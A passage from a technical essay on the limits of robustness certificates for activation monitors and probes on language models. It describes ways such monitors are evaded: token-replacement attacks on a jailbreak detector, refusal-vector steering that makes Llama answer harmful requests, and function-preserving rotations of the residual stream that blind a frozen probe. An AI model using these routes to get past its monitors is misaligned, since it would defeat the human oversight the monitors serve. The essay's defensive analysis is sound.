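Kezins and colleagues call these percentages probabilistic certificates, but the proof covers only the step from the fitted cloud to the percentage. The percentages are not worst-case guarantees. A Gaussian cloud extends without limit in every direction, so even when the coverage rounds to 100%, part of the cloud lies below the threshold, and an attacker will look for that part.

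The cloud may also describe the activations poorly. Coverage and the share of toxic test texts flagged should estimate roughly the same quantity, but for BERT coverage is 55% and the share flagged is 86%. At the lower threshold, BERT's coverage is 100%, although some of the texts used to fit the cloud score below that threshold. For Llama, 10,000 texts are too few to estimate all the correlations among 4,096 entries, so the mixture omits these correlations. In the two-entry example, a correlation of 0.9 would lower the true share from 84% to 77%, and a correlation of −0.9 would raise it to 99.7%. Counting how many of the 10,000 texts score above the threshold would estimate the share without any assumption about the cloud's shape.

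Both the boxes and the mixtures cover only the classification head. A counterexample is a vector, and Kezins and colleagues have no way to turn it into text or to tell whether any text produces it. Similarly, a box that passed would not show that a reworded harmful text still lands inside it, and it would cover only the kind of harm in the texts used to build it, which here is toxicity.

### Why bounds on a whole network collapse

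A proof that covered every step from the text to the monitor's verdict would remove this limit, but interval bounds lose information as they pass through the network. Suppose two neurons both equal x, which lies between −1 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it between −2 and 2 because it doesn't track that the two neurons are equal.

Such losses can compound. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, study networks that read text one token at a time and update a running state. In one of their examples, each step replaces the state (h₁, h₂) with

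(0.6h₁ + 0.6h₂, −0.6h₁ + 0.6h₂)

and then adds the new input. Leaving the input aside, the step turns the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by about 15%. If both entries start between −1 and 1, after two steps they lie between −0.72 and 0.72. Interval bounds give −1.44 to 1.44, because each step draws a new upright box around a tilted square. After 20 steps the true range is about ±0.04 and the bound is about ±38. The network damps every perturbation, but the proof fails anyway. Mathematicians call this the wrapping effect.

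Xie and Alanwar measured the problem on small two-layer networks that classify film reviews. Their looseness measure compares the drop in margin that interval bounds allow with the drop that the network's true sensitivity implies, for very small perturbations. A perfect bound has a looseness of 1. In ordinarily trained networks whose states don't rotate, looseness ranged from 508 to 178,000. In networks with rotating states, it averaged 4.8 × 10⁶⁵. Replacing the boxes with disks, which keep their shape when they rotate, reduced this to between 5,200 and 6,200 for the same networks, so most of the looseness came from the shape of the set rather than from fragility in the networks. Training the networks to keep the bounds tight reduced looseness to about 2 in the non-rotating designs.

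The results were also poor for LSTMs and GRUs, older recurrent designs in which the state helps control its own updates. Interval bounds certified nothing when the perturbed token was 128 or more positions before the end. A tighter method called CROWN, which tracks linear relationships between values, still worked at a distance of 64 tokens but took almost three minutes to compute each bound. Recurrent activation monitors could have the same problem.

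When the permitted changes were synonym substitutions, interval bounds certified none of the reviews for the ordinarily trained networks. Attacks showed that at most about half of the reviews were robust, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to about half.

Transformers are also hard to certify with intervals because an attention layer multiplies queries by keys computed from the same text, and separate intervals lose the connection between them. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, use more elaborate shapes that preserve it. They test whether an attention head keeps giving the most weight to the same token when the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, change slightly. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, they certified 41.1% of cases, and a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9%, so the true share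 of stable cases lies between the two. Each sample took about 45 minutes. Beyond the first layer, the computation relies on an error estimate from sampling, with a safety factor, so these results are not strict proofs.

The certified changes were also small. In the smallest GPT-2, the method certified none of four candidate heads in the first layer when each embedding entry could change by up to 0.002. According to the paper's calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token.

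Bounds can be tight on very small networks. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, certify that disabling part of a network removes one skill and preserves another. Their bound propagation gave the same radius as an exact solver wherever both could run. Where the solver couldn't run, they searched for the smallest perturbation that succeeded as an attack, which puts an upper limit on the true radius. Reporting both the certified radius and the attack size is useful for any certificate, because a small certified radius alone doesn't show whether the classifier is fragile or the bound is loose.

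### A network designed for tight bounds

A developer can also choose a network that is easier to bound. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, does this with a linear state-space model, a classifier that updates its state x with each token embedding u by the rule

xₜ = Axₜ₋₁ + Buₜ

and then computes a linear score. Let a be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the matrix A. At each step the state's interval grows by a factor of at most a, and the uncertainty in the new token widens it further. If a is below 1, the total width stays below 1/(1 − a) times the width that one token adds, however long the text.

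Thapliyal trained a toy version with eight state entries on 10,000 online comments labeled toxic or harmless. Unconstrained training gave a = 1.091, and adding a penalty reduced it to 0.999. Over 64 tokens, the bound grows to about 2,900 times the width from one token in the unconstrained model and 62 times in the constrained one. For each model, the table gives the share of correctly classified comments that were certified when every entry of every embedding could change by a given amount.

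| Change per embedding entry | Constrained model | Unconstrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% |

A change of 0.0001 is well below the distance between a word's embedding and that of a typical misspelling, and a change of 0.001 reaches only the closest synonyms. The main obstacle was the classifier's small margins. Correctly classified toxic comments scored only 0.14 above the cut-off on average, while a change of 0.001 could typically move the score by 0.11 to 0.18 in either direction.

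Xie and Alanwar's theory contradicts Thapliyal's claims that the intervals are exact and that a < 1 separates classifiers that allow certification from those that don't. Upright boxes stay exact over time only for some matrices, such as diagonal ones or ones without negative entries, and the toy model's matrix has no such restriction. The rotating example above damps every perturbation even though a = 1.2. The toy model also doesn't need boxes, because its score is linear in the embeddings and it therefore has an exact radius, as any linear probe does. Thapliyal is therefore wrong to say that a probe can't provide such a certificate.

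The certificates also don't extend to the paper's jailbreak detector, a larger, non-linear network that reads token embeddings from the language model Mamba-130M. On three benchmarks, the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.947 to 0.993. A logistic regression on the averaged embeddings reached 1.0 on all three, and it can be certified exactly.

Attacks on this detector show that its resistance to small embedding changes may be a poor guide to its resistance to text edits. An attack that could move the embeddings by a total ℓ₂ distance of up to 0.5 lowered the average score from 3.681 to 3.675 and evaded detection on none of 20 prompts. Replacing whole tokens evaded detection on 93% of 30 plain harmful requests when the attacker could see only the score, and on all 30 when the attacker could also use the detector's weights. Neither token attack worked on requests wrapped in a jailbreak template.

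### Smoothing a whole pipeline

Randomized smoothing, which relies on votes, avoids these loose bounds. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply it to image classifiers by adding noise to a latent code, the list of numbers from which an image generator produces a picture. Each vote runs both the generator and the classifier, so the certificate covers every step from the latent code to the predicted class. They compare an ordinary classifier with a concept-bottleneck model, which predicts readable attributes of the image and then derives the class from them.

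The readable layer did not increase the certified radius. On generated pictures of birds, with noise of standard deviation 0.10, the smoothed ordinary classifier kept the original label on 81.7% of images and had an average certified radius of 0.103. For the concept-bottleneck model, the figures were 77.2% and 0.092. On an easier task with ten classes, both classifiers kept every label and had a radius of 0.246. This radius is 2.46 times the noise level, about the most that 1,000 unanimous votes can certify, so it reflects the number of votes rather than the classifiers.

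The same study also smoothed over the attributes, flipping each one at random inside the generator. The radius is then a number of changed attributes, which is easier to interpret than a distance. With a flip probability of 0.2, both classifiers on the ten-class task tolerated changes to about three of 18 attributes on average. On the bird pictures, the average was below 0.01 attributes, and flipping a single random attribute changed more than 40% of the predictions.

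Both experiments add noise in the generator rather than to the classifier's activations, so the certificates apply only to images that the generator can produce. The evaluation also used only images on which the two classifiers already agreed. A radius in the generator's latent space can't be used as a radius for an activation monitor, because steps of equal size in the two spaces don't necessarily change the image or text by the same amount.

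## What a valid certificate leaves open when the model is fixed

Suppose the model's weights never change and a probe's certificate is correct, with the largest possible certified radius, which is easy to achieve for a linear probe. The certificate still guarantees only that the probe gives the same verdict at nearby activations as at h, whether or not that verdict is right.

### Constant but wrong

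The earlier linear probe, with ‖w‖ = 2 and b = 0, misses a harmful prompt that scores −6. The certified radius is 6/2 = 3, the same as for the harmful prompt that scored 6. Here it guarantees that the probe will still miss the prompt under any perturbation shorter than 3.

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) states the general point as a theorem. A certificate may belong to a correct or an incorrect class, so its existence gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input. Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and always predicts the same class with an expectation of 0.75. With two classes, randomized smoothing certifies every input at a radius of σΦ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.67σ, however inaccurate the classifier is. Cullen and colleagues point out that the radius is a bound on the distance to the nearest input that changes the verdict, although papers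 often describe it as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If an attacker has already made the monitor classify a harmful activation as harmless, the nearest input that changes the verdict may be one the monitor would classify correctly.

A developer can allow for this by counting only the harmful test cases that the probe both flags and certifies. The four harmful prompts in the earlier table of error rates scored 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.40 on the probability scale. With a threshold of 0.50 and ‖w‖ = 2, their radii are 1.47, 0.69, 0.10 and 0.20. The probe misses the last prompt, yet that prompt's radius is twice the third's, so an average over all four would count an error as evidence of robustness. If the developer requires a radius of at least 0.5, two of the four count. For a linear probe, though, this count is the same as recall at a stricter threshold, because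 requiring a radius r is equivalent to raising the cut-off on the score by r‖w‖. Here the cut-off rises from 0 to 1, or from 0.50 to about 0.73 on the probability scale. The labels still come from people and the prompts from a test set, so the count has the usual weaknesses of testing.

Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates can also help an attacker by ruling out regions the attacker would otherwise have to search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access. For a linear probe, the verdict and the radius together reveal the score up to a constant factor. Thapliyal's token-replacement attack needed only the score to evade detection on most plain harmful requests.

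### When the true label changes inside the ball

A larger radius is not always better, because the ball may grow to include inputs for which the other verdict is correct. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such an input an invariance adversarial example. A perturbation within the stated size has changed the true label but not the classifier's verdict, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

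One study tested a published classifier of handwritten digits with a proof that it gives the right answer on 87% of test images even if every pixel changes by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers edited images within that limit to turn one digit into another, then asked 40 people what they saw. The classifier agreed with people on 63% of 100 automated edits and 12% of 50 edits made by hand. People saw a new digit in 37% of the automated edits and 88% of the manual ones, so the classifier did about as well as if it had ignored the edits. The proof was correct, but its limit was too large for the task because it allowed edits that changed the right answer.

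Choosing a better distance measure is hard. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with a task if every input is closer to all inputs that share its label than to any input with a different label. With such a distance, anyone could classify a new input by finding the nearest labeled example, so constructing one is as hard as solving the task perfectly. Without one, a small ball around an input leaves out harmless variations, and a large ball includes real changes of meaning. Similarly, Kezins and colleagues note that their regions of harmful activations may include harmless ones if drawn too large.

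A classifier with this fault can still do well on its test set. Digit datasets contain tidy, centred digits and few in-between shapes, so a feature can separate the classes by a wide margin even if it doesn't define the digit. A probe trained only on obviously harmful and obviously harmless prompts could have wide margins for the same reason.

Linear probes have an extreme form of this invariance. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) observe in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that a linear classifier's sensitivity depends on the direction it stretches most, while its invariance depends on the directions it shrinks or ignores. A linear probe on 4,096 entries ignores 4,095 independent directions. If some kinds of harm show up only along those directions, the probe misses them however far the activation moves along them. Jacobsen and colleagues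 built a classifier that distinguishes two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions but ignores ten of the coordinates. It was almost perfect on test data, yet they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's output.

People can decide the true label of a digit by looking at it, but nobody can look at an activation and say whether it is harmful, so its true label needs a definition. One option is to use the label of the text that produced the activation. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token, so no activation would get two labels. But this definition gives no label to an activation that no text produces. The other option is to insert the activation into the running model, let it continue, and judge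 what it writes. This labels every activation, but a harmful request that the model refuses counts as harmful under the first definition and harmless under the second.

Under the second definition, a small change can matter a lot. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026), steering Llama-3-8B with a refusal vector raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 4% to 99%. If that vector were perpendicular to w, a linear probe reading the same layer would give the same score before and after steering.

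### Activations that no prompt produces

A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, and the model limits its length. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, though very large, and a fixed model maps them to a finite set of activations. A norm ball contains infinitely many points, so almost all of the volume the certificate covers is unreachable for someone who can only write prompts.

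Mishra and colleagues prove that adding a steering vector to an activation almost surely gives a result outside that finite set. The same would be true of a random vector, but a steering vector is usually the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. Because it is built from activations that prompts do produce, adding it might have led to another activation in the set.

1. Fix two prompts and the sets used to compute the steering vector. Let g(θ) be the squared distance between the steered activation of the first prompt and the ordinary activation of the second, as a function of the model's weights θ. The two match only if g(θ) = 0.
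2. If the model's components are smooth enough, g is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, x² − 3x + 2 is zero only at 1 and 2, and a random number misses both.
3. Construct one setting of the weights for which g is not zero. This rules out the first possibility.
4. Training starts from random weights, which miss a set with no volume with probability 1. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that a finite number of gradient-descent steps doesn't change this.
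5. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and finitely many sets with no volume still have no volume when combined. With probability 1, then, no prompt matches.

A further theorem shows that if someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next token.

The experiments used three models with at most about a billion parameters. An algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues tries every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeps the one that reproduces the activation. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. Mishra and colleagues also placed up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new one. With 32 or more, the model often stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. The prompt and the steering vector changed behaviour in similar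 ways through different activations.

The theorem is about exact matches, but a monitor can give two activations the same verdict when they only nearly match. If a prompt came within 0.001 of a steered activation, the probe in the running example would score the two within 0.002 of each other. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. Their proof also doesn't cover rounding in real hardware, although they found similar results on a model compressed to 4-bit precision.

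These activations are unreachable because a user can choose only among the embeddings of real tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that someone who could set the input embeddings freely could produce any activation. Each sublayer of a modern transformer computes x + f(LN(x)), where LN rescales its input to a bounded length, so f(LN(x)) is bounded too. Reaching a target y requires an x equal to y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side maps a large enough ball into itself, so such an x exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Repeating this step from the last sublayer back to the first gives input embeddings that produce the target activation.

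Activations that no prompt can produce don't invalidate a certificate, but they can make it understate the monitor's robustness. A linear probe's certified radius is the distance from the activation h to the nearest point on the decision boundary, and there is no reason to expect any prompt to produce that point.

### Where reworded prompts land

The ball also leaves out activations that users can easily produce. Replacing a word makes a discrete change to the model's input, which passes through every layer below the probe, and the available bounds on those layers are too loose to limit where the activation ends up. Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons between prompts on six language models and never found two prompts whose last-token activations were within 0.000001 of each other, the cut-off for a match. In the GPT-2 and Gemma-3 families, even the closest pairs were much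 further apart than that, and in the smallest GPT-2 the distances grew with depth. These measurements don't show how often rewording a prompt moves its activation outside the ball, which depends on the probe's certified radius at that layer and on how far the rewording moves the activation.

Rewording can also make a property harder to read from the activations. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in ten models. On simple statements in their original wording, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. They then added typos, translated the statements, or rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from Star Wars. The probes performed worse as the text became less like ordinary writing. Each altered version had its own newly trained probes, so the loss came from the activations rather than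 from a probe fitted to different wording.

Other results are mixed. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) found a direction that separated "honest" from "dishonest" activations almost perfectly, but its AUROC fell to near chance on paraphrased questions. This is weaker evidence about a fixed model, because the two kinds of activation came from versions of the model that were fine-tuned differently. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe for correct answers, trained on the original wording, still reached an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. But the rewording only added an opening phrase such as "Simply put", which is a much easier test than typos or translation.

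These AUROC figures don't measure how far rewording moves the activations. A reworded prompt's activation can be far outside the certified ball and still get the same verdict if most of the movement is perpendicular to w. To cover rewordings, a proof would need to bound how much they can change the score, which requires a description of all the texts that mean the same thing as the original prompt.

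### An attacker with no starting point

The case against norm balls in security is older than activation monitors. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) reviewed more than fifty papers on defences against small perturbations and asked who would attack that way. It sorted attackers by what they are free to do. The most restricted can only make unnoticeable changes to an input they didn't choose. Others must preserve the content of a given input, produce something that doesn't look suspicious, or deliver a particular payload in any form they like. The least restricted can submit anything. The paper found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers had to make unnoticeable changes.

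Attackers often don't need to stay close to an existing input. A spammer can write a message from scratch, a malware author needs only a program that works, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Distance in the usual norms is also a poor measure of how noticeable a change is. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it changes most images a great deal in any of those norms.

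Like a spammer, a jailbreaker can use any wording that works, in this case to get an answer to a harmful question. A norm ball is centred on an original activation, but an attacker who writes a prompt from scratch hasn't started from one. The certificate around a plainly worded request therefore doesn't constrain this attacker.

Carlini and colleagues defend norm balls by arguing that a system which fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic ones. This argument is weaker for activations than for images, because anyone can submit a slightly altered image, but there may be no text that produces a given slightly altered activation. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B that its developers had trained to resist perturbations of its activations. Steering still got it to answer harmful requests 91% of the time. Forcing its reply to begin with "Here"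 never did, but this worked 93% of the time on the original model. Failing under steering therefore didn't imply failing under this text attack, though it was only one simple attack and other prompts may well work.

### The case for the ball

That version of Llama had gone through latent adversarial training, which provides the best argument for norm balls around activations. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) repeatedly searched for the perturbation within a ball that most increased a model's error, added it to a hidden layer, and trained the model to behave well despite it. The perturbations stood in for failures that developers hadn't thought of, and the researchers stated that their threat model was not an attacker with access to the activations. An activation that triggers a hidden failure is easier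 to find than an input that does, which may be very hard to find. On this view, covering activations that no input produces is an advantage, since the developer doesn't need to know which ones inputs can reach.

Latent adversarial training worked well on images. Casper and colleagues measured the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness to 18 kinds of attack that they had not used in training, and the method improved this trade-off by 68% more than training on perturbed images did. For a text classifier, its advantage over training on perturbed word embeddings was about 1%. In text generation, they tried to remove trojans (hidden triggers) that they had planted. The method did better than the alternative on one dataset and worse on another, and every method they tried strengthened the trojans under some settings. They also found the size of the perturbation hard to interpret or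 to choose in a principled way.

That problem is manageable in training, because a developer can try several sizes, test each resulting model on held-out failures, and keep the best. A certificate gives no such feedback, because the proof is valid whether the failures that matter lie inside the ball or far outside it. The monitor flags any harmful activation inside a ball certified as harmful, so every successful evasion lies outside all such balls. A developer needs to know how many new harmful activations fall inside them. Kezins and colleagues ran this kind of test with boxes instead of balls, and most new harmful activations fell outside the box for Llama. Balls might do better or worse, but someone would have to measure that, and the evidence would be a test result rather than a proof.

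The ball does work as a model of changes made directly to the activation. In the running example, rounding just before the probe moves the activation by at most 0.32. If an engineer also adds a vector of length 2 at that point, the total change is at most 2.32, so a verdict with a radius of 3 holds whatever the vector's direction. This is useful when the vector varies between requests and only its length is known. The verdict may not hold if the engineer adds the same vector at an earlier layer, because the layers in between may enlarge it before it reaches the probe.

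These are engineering tolerances, and the certificate is a good way to check them. They offer little security, because an attacker who can write to the activations need not limit changes to length 3 and may be able to switch the monitor off.

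## Why no perturbation radius covers a change of representation

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the monitored model and keeps the old probe. Fine-tuning changes the activation for every prompt, so the old certificates are useful only if they also cover the new activations.

### The order of the quantifiers

Let V(h) be the monitor's verdict on an activation h. A certificate of radius r for a prompt x is a statement about one model, with weights θ:

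for every δ with ‖δ‖ < r, V(φ_θ(x) + δ) = V(φ_θ(x))

A developer who plans to update the model needs a different statement:

for every θ′ that training might produce and every prompt x, V(φ_θ′(x)) = V(φ_θ(x))

The first statement gives each model θ some radius r for each prompt x, but r may depend on both, so it doesn't follow that any one radius holds for every later model. The first statement would imply the second if every update moved every activation by less than its radius, but a proof about the probe alone can't establish that.

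A norm ball lets each activation move independently, so someone who perturbs activations has to find a new perturbation for each prompt. A weight update moves the activations of all prompts at once, by amounts that depend on the same new weights, so it can lower the monitor's score for every harmful prompt together.

### Rotating the residual stream

Some weight changes alter every activation without changing any output. These function-preserving changes show most clearly what a certificate does not cover. The most important one for probes is a rotation of the residual stream. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning that QᵀQ = I. Multiplying vectors by Q preserves their lengths and the angles between them, so Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

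Each attention or MLP layer turns the stream h into h + F(N(h)), where N is RMSNorm, the normalization in Qwen and Llama-style models. RMSNorm rescales a vector of d entries to length √d. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) lists the weights that have to change, following a theorem from the 2024 compression method SliceGPT.

1. Multiply every token embedding by Q. The stream now starts at Qh instead of h.
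2. Leave RMSNorm alone. Qh has the same length as h, so N(Qh) = QN(h).
3. Replace every matrix W that reads from the stream with WQᵀ. Since WQᵀQN(h) = WN(h), the attention layer's queries, keys and values and the MLP's hidden units keep their old values, and everything computed from them stays the same.
4. Replace every matrix W that writes to the stream with QW. The layer's update becomes QF(N(h)).
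5. Add the update to the stream. The result is Qh + QF(N(h)) = Q(h + F(N(h))), the old result rotated by Q. The next layer starts from there, and steps 2 to 5 repeat.
6. Treat the output matrix like any other matrix that reads from the stream. Every possible next token gets the same score as before.

The new model produces the same text with the same probabilities, but every activation h in its residual stream becomes Qh. All layers must use the same rotation Q because they all add to the same running total. When Gong and colleagues tested this on a small untrained transformer, a shared rotation left its predictions essentially unchanged, while a separate random rotation for each matrix changed them significantly.

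RMSNorm usually multiplies each entry by a learned gain, and unequal gains interfere with step 2. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, first multiply the gains into the next matrix, without changing any output. According to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026), if the gains stay where they are, the only exact symmetries left are reordering the entries and flipping their signs. Reordering alone breaks a frozen probe, because its weights then multiply the wrong entries.

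LayerNorm, an older design, subtracts the mean of the entries before it rescales, and most rotations change that mean. For example, LayerNorm turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), which a 90-degree rotation turns into (1, 1). Rotating first gives (−1, 3), which LayerNorm turns into (−1, 1) instead. One remedy is to use only rotations that leave the all-ones direction fixed, which still leaves d − 1 dimensions free. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes the other, which is to rewrite LayerNorm as RMSNorm by moving the subtraction into neighbouring matrices. Some models also normalize each layer's output before adding it to the stream. No later matrix can absorb unequal gains at that point, so these models have fewer exact rotations.

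### The running example after a rotation

The probe in the running example has ‖w‖ = 2 and b = 0, and the harmful prompt's activation h has length 50, a score of 6 and a certified radius of 3. The cosine of the angle between w and h is 6 / (2 × 50) = 0.06, so the angle is about 86.6 degrees. Rotating the stream by about 3.4 degrees in the plane of h and w, away from w, makes them perpendicular and reduces the score to 0. The activation moves by 3.001, just past the certified radius. At twice that rotation, the score is −6. The certificate was correct, and the model's behaviour hasn't changed, so no test of its outputs could reveal that the monitor now misses this prompt.

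The same rotation applies to the activations of every other prompt. Let c be an activation's component along the direction that lies in the plane of rotation, is perpendicular to w, and points to the same side as h. A prompt that scored s now scores about 0.998s − 0.12c. The original prompt has c = 49.9, so its score becomes 0. A second harmful prompt with s = 4 and c = 45 drops to −1.4, and a harmless one with s = −5 and c = 50 drops to −11. If all activations have a similar c, all scores fall by about 6. The AUROC then hardly changes, but a monitor with a fixed threshold may stop flagging anything.

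For any rotation Q, w·(Qh) = (Qᵀw)·h. A frozen probe on the rotated model therefore gives the same scores as a probe with weights Qᵀw on the original model, and the old certificate doesn't apply to that probe. If Q is a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, Qᵀw is a random direction, almost perpendicular to w, and the frozen probe is no better than one with random weights. Replacing w with Qw restores the original scores and certified radii.

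### Why a larger radius does not help

The certificate does cover small rotations. In the example, any rotation that turns h by less than about 3.4 degrees moves it by less than 3. A probe with wider margins could cover larger rotations, but not necessarily all of them.

Suppose a monitor's verdict at an activation h stays the same under every rotation. Rotations can carry h to any vector of the same length, so the verdict must be the same at all of those vectors. If this holds for every activation, the verdict depends only on the activation's length. A linear probe gets its information about harm from the activation's direction, which such a monitor can't use.

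If every prompt's certified radius were more than twice the length of its activation, the monitor would flag everything or nothing. Suppose an activation h has length 50. The farthest vector of that length is −h, at a distance of 100, so a ball around h with a radius above 100 contains every activation of length 50 or less. In the same way, for any two prompts with such radii, the shorter activation lies inside the longer one's ball, so both prompts get the same verdict.

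Some function-preserving changes alter even the length of the activation vector. Li and Shen also multiply the whole stream by a positive number, which RMSNorm then divides out. This cancellation is very slightly inexact in real implementations, which add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. With the stricter cut-off of 2.2 from the earlier example, dividing the stream by 3 lowers the score from 6 to 2, so the monitor no longer raises a flag.

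Rotation and scaling together can turn any nonzero activation into any other. A perturbation set that covers all these changes must therefore contain every nonzero activation, so replacing the ball with another shape, such as a box, does not help. A probe could be certified on such a set only if it classifies all nonzero activations the same way.

### What a rotation leaves unchanged

A rotation Q preserves the inner product of any two activations, since (Qg)·(Qh) = g·h, so it also preserves their lengths and the distance and angle between them. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, rotated the activations of a small Qwen model by increasing amounts. The squared distance between the original and rotated activations grew to about 700,000, while measures of their difference based on inner products stayed at zero to machine precision.

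A developer can correct for a rotation by recomputing the probe on the updated model. One simple kind of probe sets w to the average activation on harmful texts minus the average on harmless ones. If the update rotates the activations by Q, recomputing both averages from the same texts turns w into Qw. This needs no new labels, but the probe is no longer frozen, and the developer has to rerun the texts after every update. The correction fails if any step treats the activation's entries separately, for example by rescaling each one to the same spread.

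*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) tests how changes that preserve a model's function affect a score that judges whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The score was recomputed entirely from the current activations, but one part of the calculation shuffled each entry separately. Karasan applied five such changes to each of five models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and kept the original thresholds. In the median comparison, 26% of the decisions changed, and in the worst, 44% did. Rerunning the calculation with new random numbers on the original models changed none of 1,200 decisions. Two alternative scores built from inner products moved by less than 0.0000001 and separated texts with the evidence from texts without it about as well as the original score.

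Preserving a model's inner products does not necessarily preserve its behaviour. Han restored the internal geometry of a damaged model until its similarity to the original, on a measure based on inner products, was about 0.99 out of 1. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still 100 to 10,000 times worse. So a developer who finds the geometry almost unchanged after an update can't conclude that the model behaves as before.

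### Does training rotate models?

The proof shows that some weights defeat the certificate, but it does not show that training finds them. There is good reason to doubt that fine-tuning would, because all rotated copies of a model have the same outputs and so the same training loss. The gradient therefore has no component along the rotations, and plain gradient descent does not directly favor any of them. Some rotation can still occur as a by-product, because real optimizers take finite, noisy steps and often rescale each weight's gradient separately.

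Fine-tuning seems to leave much of a model's coordinate system intact. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) matched the hidden units of two models by the similarity of their weights and checked whether matching units had the same positions in both. This test identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the same architecture, including pairs with a model trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2. A random rotation or reordering would have destroyed the match.

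Direct tests of frozen probes also support this reply. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models. He applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model, a chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on a stronger model's outputs. The direction from the average safe activation to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on the benchmark used for training changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

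A norm ball would have been far too pessimistic here. In the reasoning models, the cosine between a prompt's old and new activations was between 0.79 and 0.96. An activation of length 50 that turned by that much and kept its length would move by 14 to 32, far more than the radius of 3 in the running example. Most of this movement does little harm if it is perpendicular to w. The change harmed the probes' ranking less than their default threshold, at which they flagged 29–42% of harmless but alarming requests on the base models and 38–68% on the reasoning models.

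Models trained from different random starting weights can have different representations. Zhu and colleagues explain part of the reason. Random starting weights make no ordering of the hidden units more likely than another, and common optimizers treat all orderings alike, so every ordering is equally likely at the end of training.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, looked for rotations relating the activations of nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random starts. Pythia-70m is a small language model with 512-entry activations. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds activations from a set of learned features, on one copy and applied it to the others. From the third layer on, its reconstructions were on average worse than always guessing the mean activation. Fitting one rotation per layer for each pair of models raised the explained variance to between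 0.85 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

The fitted rotations looked random. By a standard measure, their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, and random rotations in 512 dimensions would average about 32.00. On the same measure, the 3.4-degree rotation in the running example is 0.085, while a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions would be about 90. A long training run can also rotate the coordinates, and the measure reached 16.8 between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one copy's training.

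The evidence doesn't fully support McCann's conclusion that separately trained models compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates. In a smaller toy model from the same work, an autoencoder rebuilt random noise almost as well as real activations when the noise had the same means and correlations, so high explained variance doesn't show that individual features line up. A stricter test compared how strongly each feature responded to the same text in two Pythia copies. The average correlation rose from at most 0.08 before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, so rotation accounts for much of the difference between these models, but not all of it.

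Li and Shen reached a similar result by averaging the weights of separately trained models, which normally produces a useless model because the two sets of weights use different coordinates. The loss barrier is the loss of the worst blend of two models minus the average loss of the two originals. For a pair of one-billion-parameter Pythia models, it fell from 4.60 to 0.23 after Li and Shen searched for function-preserving changes that would line the models up. Rotation alone wasn't enough, since leaving out one kind of change inside the attention heads doubled the barrier for a smaller Pythia model. The barrier stayed much higher for OLMo-7B, which is from a different model family.

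A frozen probe may well keep working after the model is fine-tuned, although no certificate guarantees this. There is no reason to expect it to work on a model trained from scratch, even one with the same architecture.

### Moved, removed or wrong from the start

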